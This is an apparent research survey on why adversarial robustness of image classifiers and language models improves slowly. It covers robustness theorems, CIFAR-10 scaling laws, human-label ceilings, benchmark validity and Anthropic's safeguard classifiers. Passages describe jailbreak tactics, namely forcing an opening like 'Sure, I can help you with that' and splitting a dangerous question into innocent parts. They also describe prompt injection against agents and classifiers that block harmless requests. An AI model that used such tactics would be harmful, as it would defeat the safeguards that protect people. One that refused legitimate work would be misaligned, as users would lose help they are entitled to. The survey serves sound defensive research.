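The main reply is that the extra data doesn't need labels. In the two-class problem, a single labelled example is enough to train a classifier that is right 99% of the time, and that classifier can label as many further examples as the developer can collect. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that, in a closely related setting, unlabelled data makes robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. On CIFAR-10, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled images gave over 95%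 of the improvement expected from the same number of labelled images.

The history of the CIFAR-10 record supports both the theorem and the reply. Robustness did need far more data than the 50,000 images in the original training set, but developers could use unlabelled photographs and synthetic images instead of paying people for labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) proves that a larger training set can widen the gap between robust and ordinary models.

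### Accuracy and robustness can conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a problem in which a highly accurate classifier cannot be robust, even with unlimited data.

Each example has one strong clue, which points to the right class 95% of the time and can withstand small changes. It also has many weak clues, each barely better than chance. A classifier that averages the weak clues can exceed 99% accuracy. But an attacker can shift every weak clue slightly and make them as a group look as though they came from the other class.

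To be right 99% of the time, a classifier must usually trust the weak clues when they disagree with the strong one. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of cases, and the classifier can afford to make mistakes in only 1% of all cases, so it must side with the weak clues in at least four-fifths of the disagreements. An attacker can now take an example whose strong clue is right and reverse its weak clues. To the classifier, this looks exactly like an ordinary example of the other class with a misleading strong clue, so it gives the wrong answer at least four times out of five. Its robust accuracy is at most

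$$0.95 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.19$$

or 19%. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%, and one that uses only the strong clue gets 95% with or without an attack. The developer has to choose between a few points of ordinary accuracy and most of the robustness.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images don't have this structure. They compared each training image in CIFAR-10 with every training image from a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value. The closest pair were 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 brightness steps out of 255. The attacker may change each value by only 8 steps. Three other image datasets were also well separated, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images.

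They then proved that separation makes perfect robustness possible. If images from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can measure the distance from a new image to each class and choose the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the answer stays the same. In the problem from Tsipras and colleagues, the two classes overlap, so this construction doesn't apply.

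The proof has a large gap, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It shows that a perfect classifier exists but not how to train one, and it assumes that the developer already knows every image in each class. In their experiments, an adversarially trained network was about 50 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, a difference similar to the one Schmidt and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, some of which worked better with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout raised one method's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.58% to 52.32% but slightly lowered another's.

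So accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict on these images, but in practice they usually do. Bunzel measured the loss of accuracy in VanillaBench, which compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended models with that of ordinary ("vanilla") ones. The result depends on which ordinary model serves as the reference, so VanillaBench uses several, including the best on record, the median, the median of the top ten, the best available by the year the defended model appeared, and an ordinary network with the same architecture. The table shows how many percentage points the defended models lose on average against some of these references.

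| Leaderboard | Defended models | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against same or similar architecture | Loss against exact same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on each pixel value | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, limit on overall change | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
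| ImageNet | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates the performance lost to robustness, because the ordinary model may have a better architecture. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but Bunzel often couldn't find a published score for the exact network. Of the 184 models with an architecture match, 94 are matched only to a related network.

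Some proxies are poor. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a large network popular for defences, is WideResNet-40-8. Its accuracy is 95.34%, lower than the 96.0% of WideResNet-28-10, so the comparison may understate the accuracy lost to robustness. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, removing the proxies reduces the average loss from 17.5 points to 14.0, although only ten models remain. Among models with exact matches, the largest advantage of a robust model over its ordinary counterpart is 0.39 points, on ImageNet.

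Gleave called this kind of loss in accuracy a "robustness tax" and pointed to DensePure, a leading defence from 2022. Its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was 84%, which an ordinary network had reached in 2018.

But the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not fixed. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models. The other three leaderboards show the same pattern to some degree. If every gain in robustness had to reduce accuracy, the most robust models would be the least accurate. Better methods, larger networks and more data have evidently improved both scores, though a developer with a fixed budget may still have to choose between them.

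### Smooth functions need large networks

A robust model should be smooth, meaning that small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that smoothness can require a very large network.

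They consider a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples, each a list of $d$ numbers. The labels contain some random noise, and the model fits them more closely than it could by learning only the real pattern. Under certain assumptions about the data, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the noise. A model with about $n$ parameters can fit the examples, but its Lipschitz constant will be around $\sqrt{d}$ or higher. To bring that down to around 1, the model needs about $nd$ parameters, or $d$ times as many.

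The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone has seen the data. It assumes isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function of the inputs is close to its average value almost everywhere. Such a function can't easily be high on half of the examples and low on the other half, as random labels would require. If its Lipschitz constant is $\ell$, its chance of fitting all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/\ell^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only when $p$ is at least about $nd/\ell^2$. Solving for $\ell$ gives the bound that $\ell$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

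Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimated that good robust models for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Their estimate treats each photograph as having far fewer dimensions than its number of pixel values. They called their discussion of real data "highly speculative". The true dimension of the data is unknown, and the theorem uses a different measure of change from the usual ImageNet attack. The theorem also concerns how a model fits its training data, not how it performs on new images under attack.

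Later work has extended the theorem and clarified its limits. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, proves the same bound under a weaker assumption about the data, provided that the model isn't too large relative to the number of examples. Peter also describes a July 2026 proof that nearly settles the original conjecture for two-layer networks. Some assumption about the data still seems to matter. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry and obtains a bound of about $\sqrt{n/p}$. This bound lacks the factor of $d$, so it doesn't prove that smoothness needs $d$ times as many parameters.

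Bubeck and Sellke's result is a good reason to expect robustness to need larger models than ordinary accuracy does, but it doesn't guarantee that larger models will be robust. Peter cites a study in which one simple type of network remained fragile however large it became, while another type became robust at about the predicted size. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that a developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. For language models, researchers have measured the effect of size directly.

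### Human and machine concepts

The theorems above describe how robustness can require more data, larger models and some loss of accuracy. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead examine what a trained network has learned, by asking which of all possible images it would confidently label as a cat.

They call this set of images the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To explore it, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident that it saw a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. Their main measure is

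$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation in direction $j$. If all the variation is in one direction, the result is 1. If it is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, the result is 3,072.

The result was about 3,060 dimensions for an ordinary network with 0% robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in each class. Most of the images that the network confidently classified as cats looked like noise to a person. The number of possible images usually grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the network accepts exponentially many images that people would reject (the "exponential misalignment" of the title).

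The finding suggests why attacks work. If the region that counts as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog is close to some part of it, and a small change is enough to move the picture into that region. This would also explain how a classifier can have excellent clean accuracy and no robustness. Ordinary test images are all real photographs, so accuracy on them doesn't measure what the network does with the vast number of other possible images.

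Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had smaller perceptual manifolds, and random images were further from those manifolds. The most robust networks still scored about 250 on the main measure, compared with 10 for real photographs. In a few classes with especially low scores, the generated images had begun to look like horses, dogs and deer.

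These correlations don't show what causes what. Adversarial training might reduce both the size of the region and the success of attacks without one causing the other. The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers searched for anything a network would classify as a cat, but they represented the human concept with the photographs in the dataset. People can also recognise cats in sketches, cartoons and grainy pictures. A fair measurement of the human concept would give a larger number, though probably one far below 3,060, since people don't see cats in random noise.

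Even if the theory is right, it doesn't rule out robustness. The size of these regions depends on training and has already fallen from about 3,060 to about 250. Human vision is the best evidence that it could fall much further. Salvatore and colleagues note that the small changes that fool networks do not fool people. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, people outscore the best model by roughly 16 points.

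People had an advantage in that comparison, because the attacks were designed to fool networks. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain or test millions of altered images on one person. Gleave suggested that people may also have adversarial examples, but that these are harder to find. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks outscore people on some image benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. If so, human vision may have the same tradeoff as a robust classifier, with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images in exchange for much better resistance to small changes.

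## The case that the benchmarks create the gap

People outscore the best networks on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but they still mislabel about one in ten. If nobody could label those images correctly, 100% robust accuracy would be impossible, and part of the gap between 73.71% and 100% would be due to a flaw in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such a limit by extrapolating from more than 200 training runs and by asking people to label the images that had fooled their record-setting model.

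### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether robust accuracy was low only because developers had used too little computing power. They adversarially trained eight networks of one standard design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of varying quality, and each network saw almost every image only once.

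Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The project used more than $10^{22}$ of them. Adversarial training with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much compute per training step as ordinary training.

They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data:

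$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is from having too few images. Both shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

For synthetic images as good as real ones, the best fit was $A = 6.69$, $\alpha = 0.24$, $B = 9.89$, $\beta = 0.23$ and $E = 0.48$. A second formula, a straight line fitted to the same kind of runs, converts loss into robust accuracy:

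$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%, which is the predicted plateau. Poorer images make $E$ larger. For one of the best existing generators, $E$ is 0.56, so even an infinitely large network trained on unlimited images from it would stop at about 84%.

The small exponents make progress towards the plateau very slow. Halving the first term takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. Training compute grows with the number of parameters times the number of images, so halving the removable loss takes roughly 370 times as much compute.

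The record model used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs. With $10^{25}$, several thousand times as much, the formulas predict about 80% using images from that existing generator and 86% using perfect ones. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs even with perfect images. 25,000 of the fastest AI chips available in 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do that much computation.

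The scaling law made useful predictions near the data it was fitted to. It implied that the previous record model was too large for its compute budget. A network less than a third of the size, trained with the same compute, then beat that model by about one point. Applying the same law at a larger scale produced the 73.71% record.

Estimating the plateau takes a much longer extrapolation, because the record model's loss is around 0.68 by the conversion above, far from the plateau's 0.48. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the runs puts $E$ at 0.52, which would lower the plateau to about 87%. The accuracies in these fits are also about one point too high because they come from a slightly weaker attack than AutoAttack. The limit applies to one training method and one family of networks, so a better method might have a different limit.

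### Attacked images that fool people

The human study does not depend on those formulas. From a test set of 10,000 images, AutoAttack had produced 2,629 that the record model misclassified. Three members of the research team labelled all of these, marking each guess as high or low confidence, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

People labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. To estimate a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed people would have been right about all 7,371 images the model had classified correctly. This gave 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The same calculation gave 85.31% for GPT-4.

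The agreement between the two methods is suggestive, but three raters from one laboratory are a small sample. The 90.46% is also a high estimate of human accuracy, since people would probably have made some mistakes on the other 7,371 images.

A human error doesn't always mean the image no longer fits its label, because people also mislabel small, blurry photographs that nobody has altered. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule for calling an image invalid, counting it as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly or one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set instead of 10%.

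For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice. For instance, the attack might give a photograph of a horse the features of a dog. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

The benchmark counts a classifier as wrong if it calls such an image a dog, even though a model that agreed with people about these images would seem to be working properly. A classifier could in principle still recover the right answer, because the attacked image is within 8 brightness steps of the original horse, and photographs of different CIFAR-10 classes are much further apart than that. The ceiling therefore applies to anything that sees roughly as people do, but it isn't a mathematical limit.

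Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks designed against robust networks fool people more easily than attacks designed against ordinary ones. Ordinary networks fail after changes that leave the object obvious to a person, but fooling a robust network often requires changing what the picture seems to show. Invalid images are therefore mainly a problem for the best models. They may help explain why progress slowed near the top of the leaderboard, but they can't explain why the 2018 model scored only 44%.

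### How much of the gap is real

The ceiling changes how to read the best scores. The table shows the two estimates applied to the model with the highest AutoAttack score and to the record-holder, whose score has held up better against adapted attacks.

| Highest attainable score | Share of it reached at 75.28% | Points still missing | Share of it reached at 73.71% | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
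| 100% (no correction) | 75% | 24.7 | 74% | 26.3 |
| 92.7% (without the 727 invalid images) | 81% | 17.5 | 79% | 19.0 |
| 90% (human score and predicted plateau) | 84% | 14.7 | 82% | 16.3 |

With a ceiling of 90%, a score of 75.28% is about 84% of what is attainable. The score is about 25 points short of 100%, of which 10 are unattainable and about 15 are real failures. For the record-holder, the ceiling accounts for 28% to 38% of the missing points, depending on which estimate of the ceiling is right.

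Most of the gap therefore remains after the correction. The compute estimate also suggests that the ceiling is not the main thing holding scores down. Bartoldson and colleagues found that reaching the ceiling by scale alone would take hundreds of millions of times the compute behind the record. If the ceiling were the main limit, the best models would already be close to it, and a moderate increase in training would be enough. They concluded that further progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

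Salvatore and colleagues also note that robust accuracy is only an upper bound. Correcting for invalid images raises the models' scores relative to the maximum, but accounting for undiscovered attacks would lower them by an unknown amount.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. Without them, their own model scores 79.49% and people score an estimated 96.46%. The revised benchmark would be awkward to maintain because AutoAttack produces different images for each new model, so people would have to keep checking which ones still fit their labels.

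### The size of the permitted change

The perturbation budget affects the apparent difficulty more than the invalid images do. With a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so there is no gap. If the budget is half the brightness range, an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier could do better than chance. Benchmark designers choose a budget between these extremes.

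RobustBench runs four leaderboards with different images or budgets. The table shows the figures Bunzel collected for the best model on each. All four models use MeanSparse, a defence that removes small variations from the internal signals of an adversarially trained network. The robust scores come from AutoAttack.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Best ordinary accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the robust model |
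|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 99.50% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 overall | 99.50% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 96.08% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 91.00% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The first two rows use the same test images, but changing the budget alone roughly halves the gap between the best ordinary accuracy and the best robust accuracy, from 24.2 points to 12.2.

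The overall budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes an overall change of about 1.74, more than three times the limit. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can therefore shift each value by only about 2/255 instead of 8/255. The overall budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change on a few pixels, which the other budget forbids.

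The gap depends on the choice of dataset as well as the budget. CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has a gap of 51.3 points under the same budget as the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Robust models on CIFAR-100 are also much worse at classifying unaltered images, so the attack explains only part of their low score. The best one keeps 60% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 80% on CIFAR-10.

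The 8/255 limit may be too high, since researchers originally wanted changes too small for a person to notice. In human trials, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people usually noticed changes of 4/255 or more, and noticed changes of 8/255 over 80% of the time. The paper suggests that such attacks may be too obvious to count as successful, particularly when a human operator is watching the system.

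But a person may notice that a photograph of a horse has been tampered with and still recognise the horse. Many image classifiers also run without anyone checking the images. The detection rates are a good reason to also test smaller budgets, where people usually miss the changes, but they don't make a failure at 8/255 harmless.

The budget explains the level of the scores better than their rate of improvement. A comparison such as "99% accurate normally but 74% under attack" depends heavily on the budget, which researchers chose years ago for convenience. But the budget on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard has always been 8/255, so it can't have caused the slowdown after 2021 unless the remaining images were becoming impossible to classify correctly under attack, which is the ceiling argument again.

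### Which tests count as robustness tests

Some robustness benchmarks have improved along with general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured which ones. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to combine the 12 scores into the single weighted total that best captured the differences between the models. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

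Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of +1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. In the table, a higher score on a robustness test always means a more robust model.

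| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | +0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and distractions | +0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Language questions with stronger word changes | +0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak templates that people wrote | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −0.43 |
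| GCG | Jailbreaks with an added string of computer-generated text | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers | +0.98 |
| Projected gradient descent on ImageNet | Pixel changes computed for each classifier | −0.42 |

The results differ sharply. Researchers designed ImageNet-A to test robustness, but classifiers rank almost the same on it as on ordinary ImageNet. (Its images were selected because earlier models failed on them, which also affects scores.) AdvGLUE's alterations also make little difference to the ranking. Scores on the original questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, about the same as scores on the altered ones.

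Ren and colleagues suggest that static tests may be more prone to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. Their results only partly fit this. The attack on ImageNet computes new changes for each model, but the jailbreaks came from fixed collections that attackers had developed on other models. The jailbreak tests all measure whether a model refuses, and being more capable doesn't automatically help with that. It does help on ANLI and AdvGLUE, because their questions have right answers and a more capable model gets more of them right.

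The negative correlations are weaker evidence than the positive ones. With only 26 models, a correlation of −0.3 could easily arise by chance. The result for image classifiers also depends on the choice of models. Among the 63 adversarially trained classifiers that Ren and colleagues tested, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less robust. But on the ImageNet leaderboard, the ten most robust models have higher ordinary accuracy than the rest. One possible reason is that some of the 63 were trained against smaller changes, which would reduce their ordinary accuracy less but leave them less robust to changes of 8/255.

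Later studies of language models haven't settled the direction either. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 forbidden requests in three published jailbreak templates. Across 21 models, resistance correlated at only +0.08 with scores on knowledge tests. Expanding the group to 41 models raised the correlation to +0.34, though the difference could be due to chance. Models from different developers often had similar knowledge scores but quite different resistance to jailbreaks.

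*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that several benchmarks have produced preliminary evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to attack. Part of that pattern may come from the scoring. On AgentHarm, as Wang and colleagues explain, an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. A weak agent can therefore look robust because it can't finish the task. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller of the 18 models compared, had the highest safety score on AgentHarm, at 0.89 out of 1. On InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection, it scored 0.32, almost the lowest of the group.

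To account for this problem, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends reading safety and robustness scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". It also tests each system on plain requests before adding jailbreaks to them, which separates failures caused by the jailbreak from those that would have happened anyway.

A simple scoring rule can mislead even without an attack. R-Judge gives models records of agents' behaviour and asks which ones are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

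$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so this program scores 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that it beat five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

These results suggest that the gap between robustness and capability may come from how researchers choose which tests count as robustness tests. When a robustness test tracks capability, its scores rise quickly as models improve, and researchers gradually stop treating it as a separate problem. That leaves the tests that general progress hasn't solved. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks that don't correlate with capability. This is sensible if the aim is to find neglected problems, but a collection of tests chosen this way would lag behind capability almost by definition.

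This selection matters a lot for broad claims such as "robustness improves more slowly than capability", since ANLI and ImageNet-A are counterexamples. It matters much less for CIFAR-10 under attack, because researchers adopted that test before anyone knew how slowly scores would rise, and the 2021 forecasting contest included it before the years in question. Selection also doesn't make the failures any less real, since attackers will use any kinds of fragility that general progress leaves unsolved.

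### Problems without a clear definition

Tests of language models lack even the clear rules of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on attacks and defences has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The paper expands on an argument they first published in 2025. Two of its authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have broken many published defences.

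An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image makes the classifier label it wrongly. The change must be small because a large one, such as replacing a cat with a dog, can change the correct label. Jailbreaks have no such limit. If a model should never explain how to build a bomb, then any input that gets it to do so is a successful attack, whether that input is a short question, a long role-play or thousands of words of nonsense. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model.

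The definition of a successful attack is also vague. Developers forbid "harmful" outputs, but there is no formula for deciding which outputs are harmful. Some apparent successes are trivial. For example, a user can ask a model to repeat a harmful passage the user has just supplied, and learn nothing new when the model complies.

These vague goals make strong attacks harder to find. An image attack can follow the gradient of the loss, but text consists of separate words, and no single loss function measures harm. Attackers often use a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with "Sure, I can help you with that". People still find better attacks than automatic methods do, according to Rando and colleagues. Developers can't easily train a model against the worst attacks if nobody can generate them automatically, so they mostly train against known ones.

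Robustness scores can be too low or too high. Testers usually ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to a criminal, which makes models look less robust than they are. But a defence that filters outputs with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful outputs that the judge misses.

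*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or a fail, which ignores how severe a failure is. If a new model gives only harmless fragments where an older one gave complete instructions, a pass-or-fail score may show no improvement.

Companies also update their models without announcing it. A researcher whose result differs from last year's study may not know whether the attack, the model or a hidden filter has changed. Long-term comparisons like the one for CIFAR-10, where anyone can rerun every old model, are often impossible.

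Prompt injection is a partial exception. The attacker usually wants something specific, such as an email sent to a stranger, and a tester can check directly whether the agent sent it. But the attacker can still write anything, and realistic simulated workplaces take a lot of work to build.

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view:

- Researchers may be making slower progress because they have finally turned to realistic problems. They could have invented artificial limits for jailbreaks, such as a fixed-length addition to the user's request, and chose to study real attackers instead.
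- Preventing jailbreaks may be easier than defending image classifiers. A classifier must say "cat" for cats and never for anything else, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a dangerous question into several innocent ones.
- Developers may not need a perfectly robust model if they surround it with filters and monitoring that make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this has protected users, but they warn that complicated, secret defences are hard for outsiders to test.
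- Newer models do seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks, but that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

The last exchange matters most for measuring the gap, and the paper can't settle it. Its evidence consists of case studies, not scores over time, and if current tests are as unreliable as it argues, they can't reliably show either progress or a lack of it. The title is therefore too strong, but the argument does support the narrower conclusion that a slowly rising jailbreak score is poor evidence of how quickly models are becoming robust.

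Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work concentrate on small, precisely defined problems. Classifying CIFAR-10 images under attack is such a problem, and researchers have documented slow progress on it more carefully than on any other. Vague definitions may make the situation worse for language models, but something else must be slowing progress on CIFAR-10.

### Capability tests have flaws too

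Capability benchmarks also have wrong labels, leaked answers and ceilings, yet their scores have risen quickly. Wang and colleagues cite a review that examined whether 445 language-model benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. If flawed tests were enough to cause slow progress, capability scores should have risen slowly too.

Faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified put its ceiling somewhere between 90% and 95%. If the ceiling is 90%, the same as the estimate for CIFAR-10 under attack, then the rise from 55.0% to 80.9% in about a year removed 74% of the removable error. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 removed about 31% in two years. The capability score therefore rose several times as fast even with the same ceiling.

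Capability scores eventually stop rising too, as robustness scores do. In Bunzel's records, the best ordinary accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.62% in 2018 to 90.20% in 2020 and 91.00% in 2022, and has stayed there. But ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off half a point below a perfect score, while robust accuracy levelled off about 16 points below even the lower estimate of its ceiling.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the benchmarks' flaws affect scores in different directions. Leaked answers raise capability scores. Rando and colleagues say language models learn from so much of the internet that a separate test set hardly exists any more. AutoAttack computes new changes for each model, so it has no answer key to leak, and invalid images can only lower robustness scores. Some of the difference in speed may therefore come from inflated capability scores.

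Leakage can also inflate robustness scores when a test reuses a fixed list of jailbreaks, because developers can train their models to refuse those particular prompts. And leakage can't explain all the capability gains. The AI systems that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems couldn't have seen them beforehand, because the problems were new.

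## The case that robustness has received too little effort

Another explanation for the gap is that developers train and spend for capability, so robustness rises only where someone pays for it. Davies (2025) argues for this view in *State of Jailbreaks*, drawing on two years of attacking new models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that works with most of the leading developers. Davies reports that resistance to jailbreaks has improved mainly where companies invested in it. Some people used to expect that jailbreaks would stop working once models were smart enough to understand what an attacker was doing, but Davies has seen little sign of that.

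If robustness benchmarks improve slowly because robustness has received too little effort, then robustness should vary between developers and topics with how much each developer spends on it, and much less with how capable a model is.

### Many papers, little compute

"Too little effort" could mean too little research or too little computing power. Research has not been lacking. Over more than a decade, researchers have published thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. The dozens of models submitted to the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 and 2022 barely improved the record.

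Robust image classifiers are trained with very little compute by the standards of the AI industry. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard took a little over $10^{21}$ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the compute that goes into a leading chatbot. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds $10^{25}$ operations, and the leading language models passed that threshold years ago.

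Comparing the compute used to train robust CIFAR-10 models with the compute used to train chatbots makes robustness look more neglected than it is, because sorting small pictures into ten classes takes far less compute whatever the goal. It's fairer to compare robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones, and the robust models already get far more compute and data. Even $10^{25}$ operations would add only about 6 to 12 points to the robustness record, according to the scaling formulas of Bartoldson and colleagues.

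Nobody has paid for those points, presumably because nobody earns anything from a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. Language models are a better test of the argument, because their developers have plenty of money and began spending more of it on defences in 2024.

### Why robustness costs more

A developer can prepare an ordinary training set once and reuse it. Adversarial training needs new attacks at every step, because each update changes the model and the old attacks may no longer be the most damaging.

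Developers of language models rely more on training the model to refuse and on safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers. The classifiers use extra compute on every request, even when no one is attacking. An early version of Anthropic's classifiers added about 20% to the compute needed to run the model, according to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025). It also blocked many legitimate requests, although later versions reduced both problems.

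False alarms may be the bigger commercial problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that these safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests and reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Even at that rate, nearly everyone affected could be innocent. If the safeguards trigger in 5% of sessions and one session in 10,000 is malicious, they interrupt 500 out of 10,000 sessions, and at most one of those belongs to an attacker.

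Claude Sonnet 5 shows the trade-off. In Anthropic's cyber-related coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. The trade-off can be reduced, however. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, the model's classifiers still block some harmless uses but raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

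The benefit of robustness work is invisible until someone attacks the model. A customer can try two models on a coding job and see which does better, but can't easily tell which would take longer to jailbreak into helping with a bioweapon. The victims of a bioweapon attack would mostly be strangers to both the customer and the developer.

The likely victim of prompt injection is the customer whose email or files the agent is handling, so a company that wants to sell agents has a commercial reason to defend against it. Progress should therefore be faster there than on jailbreaks that harm outsiders.

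### What safeguard classifiers achieved

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, announced in early 2025, block requests and answers that fall under a written list of forbidden categories. In Anthropic's automated tests, they reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That is a reduction of about 95%, larger than the one-year drop in failure rate on any capability benchmark in the earlier comparison.

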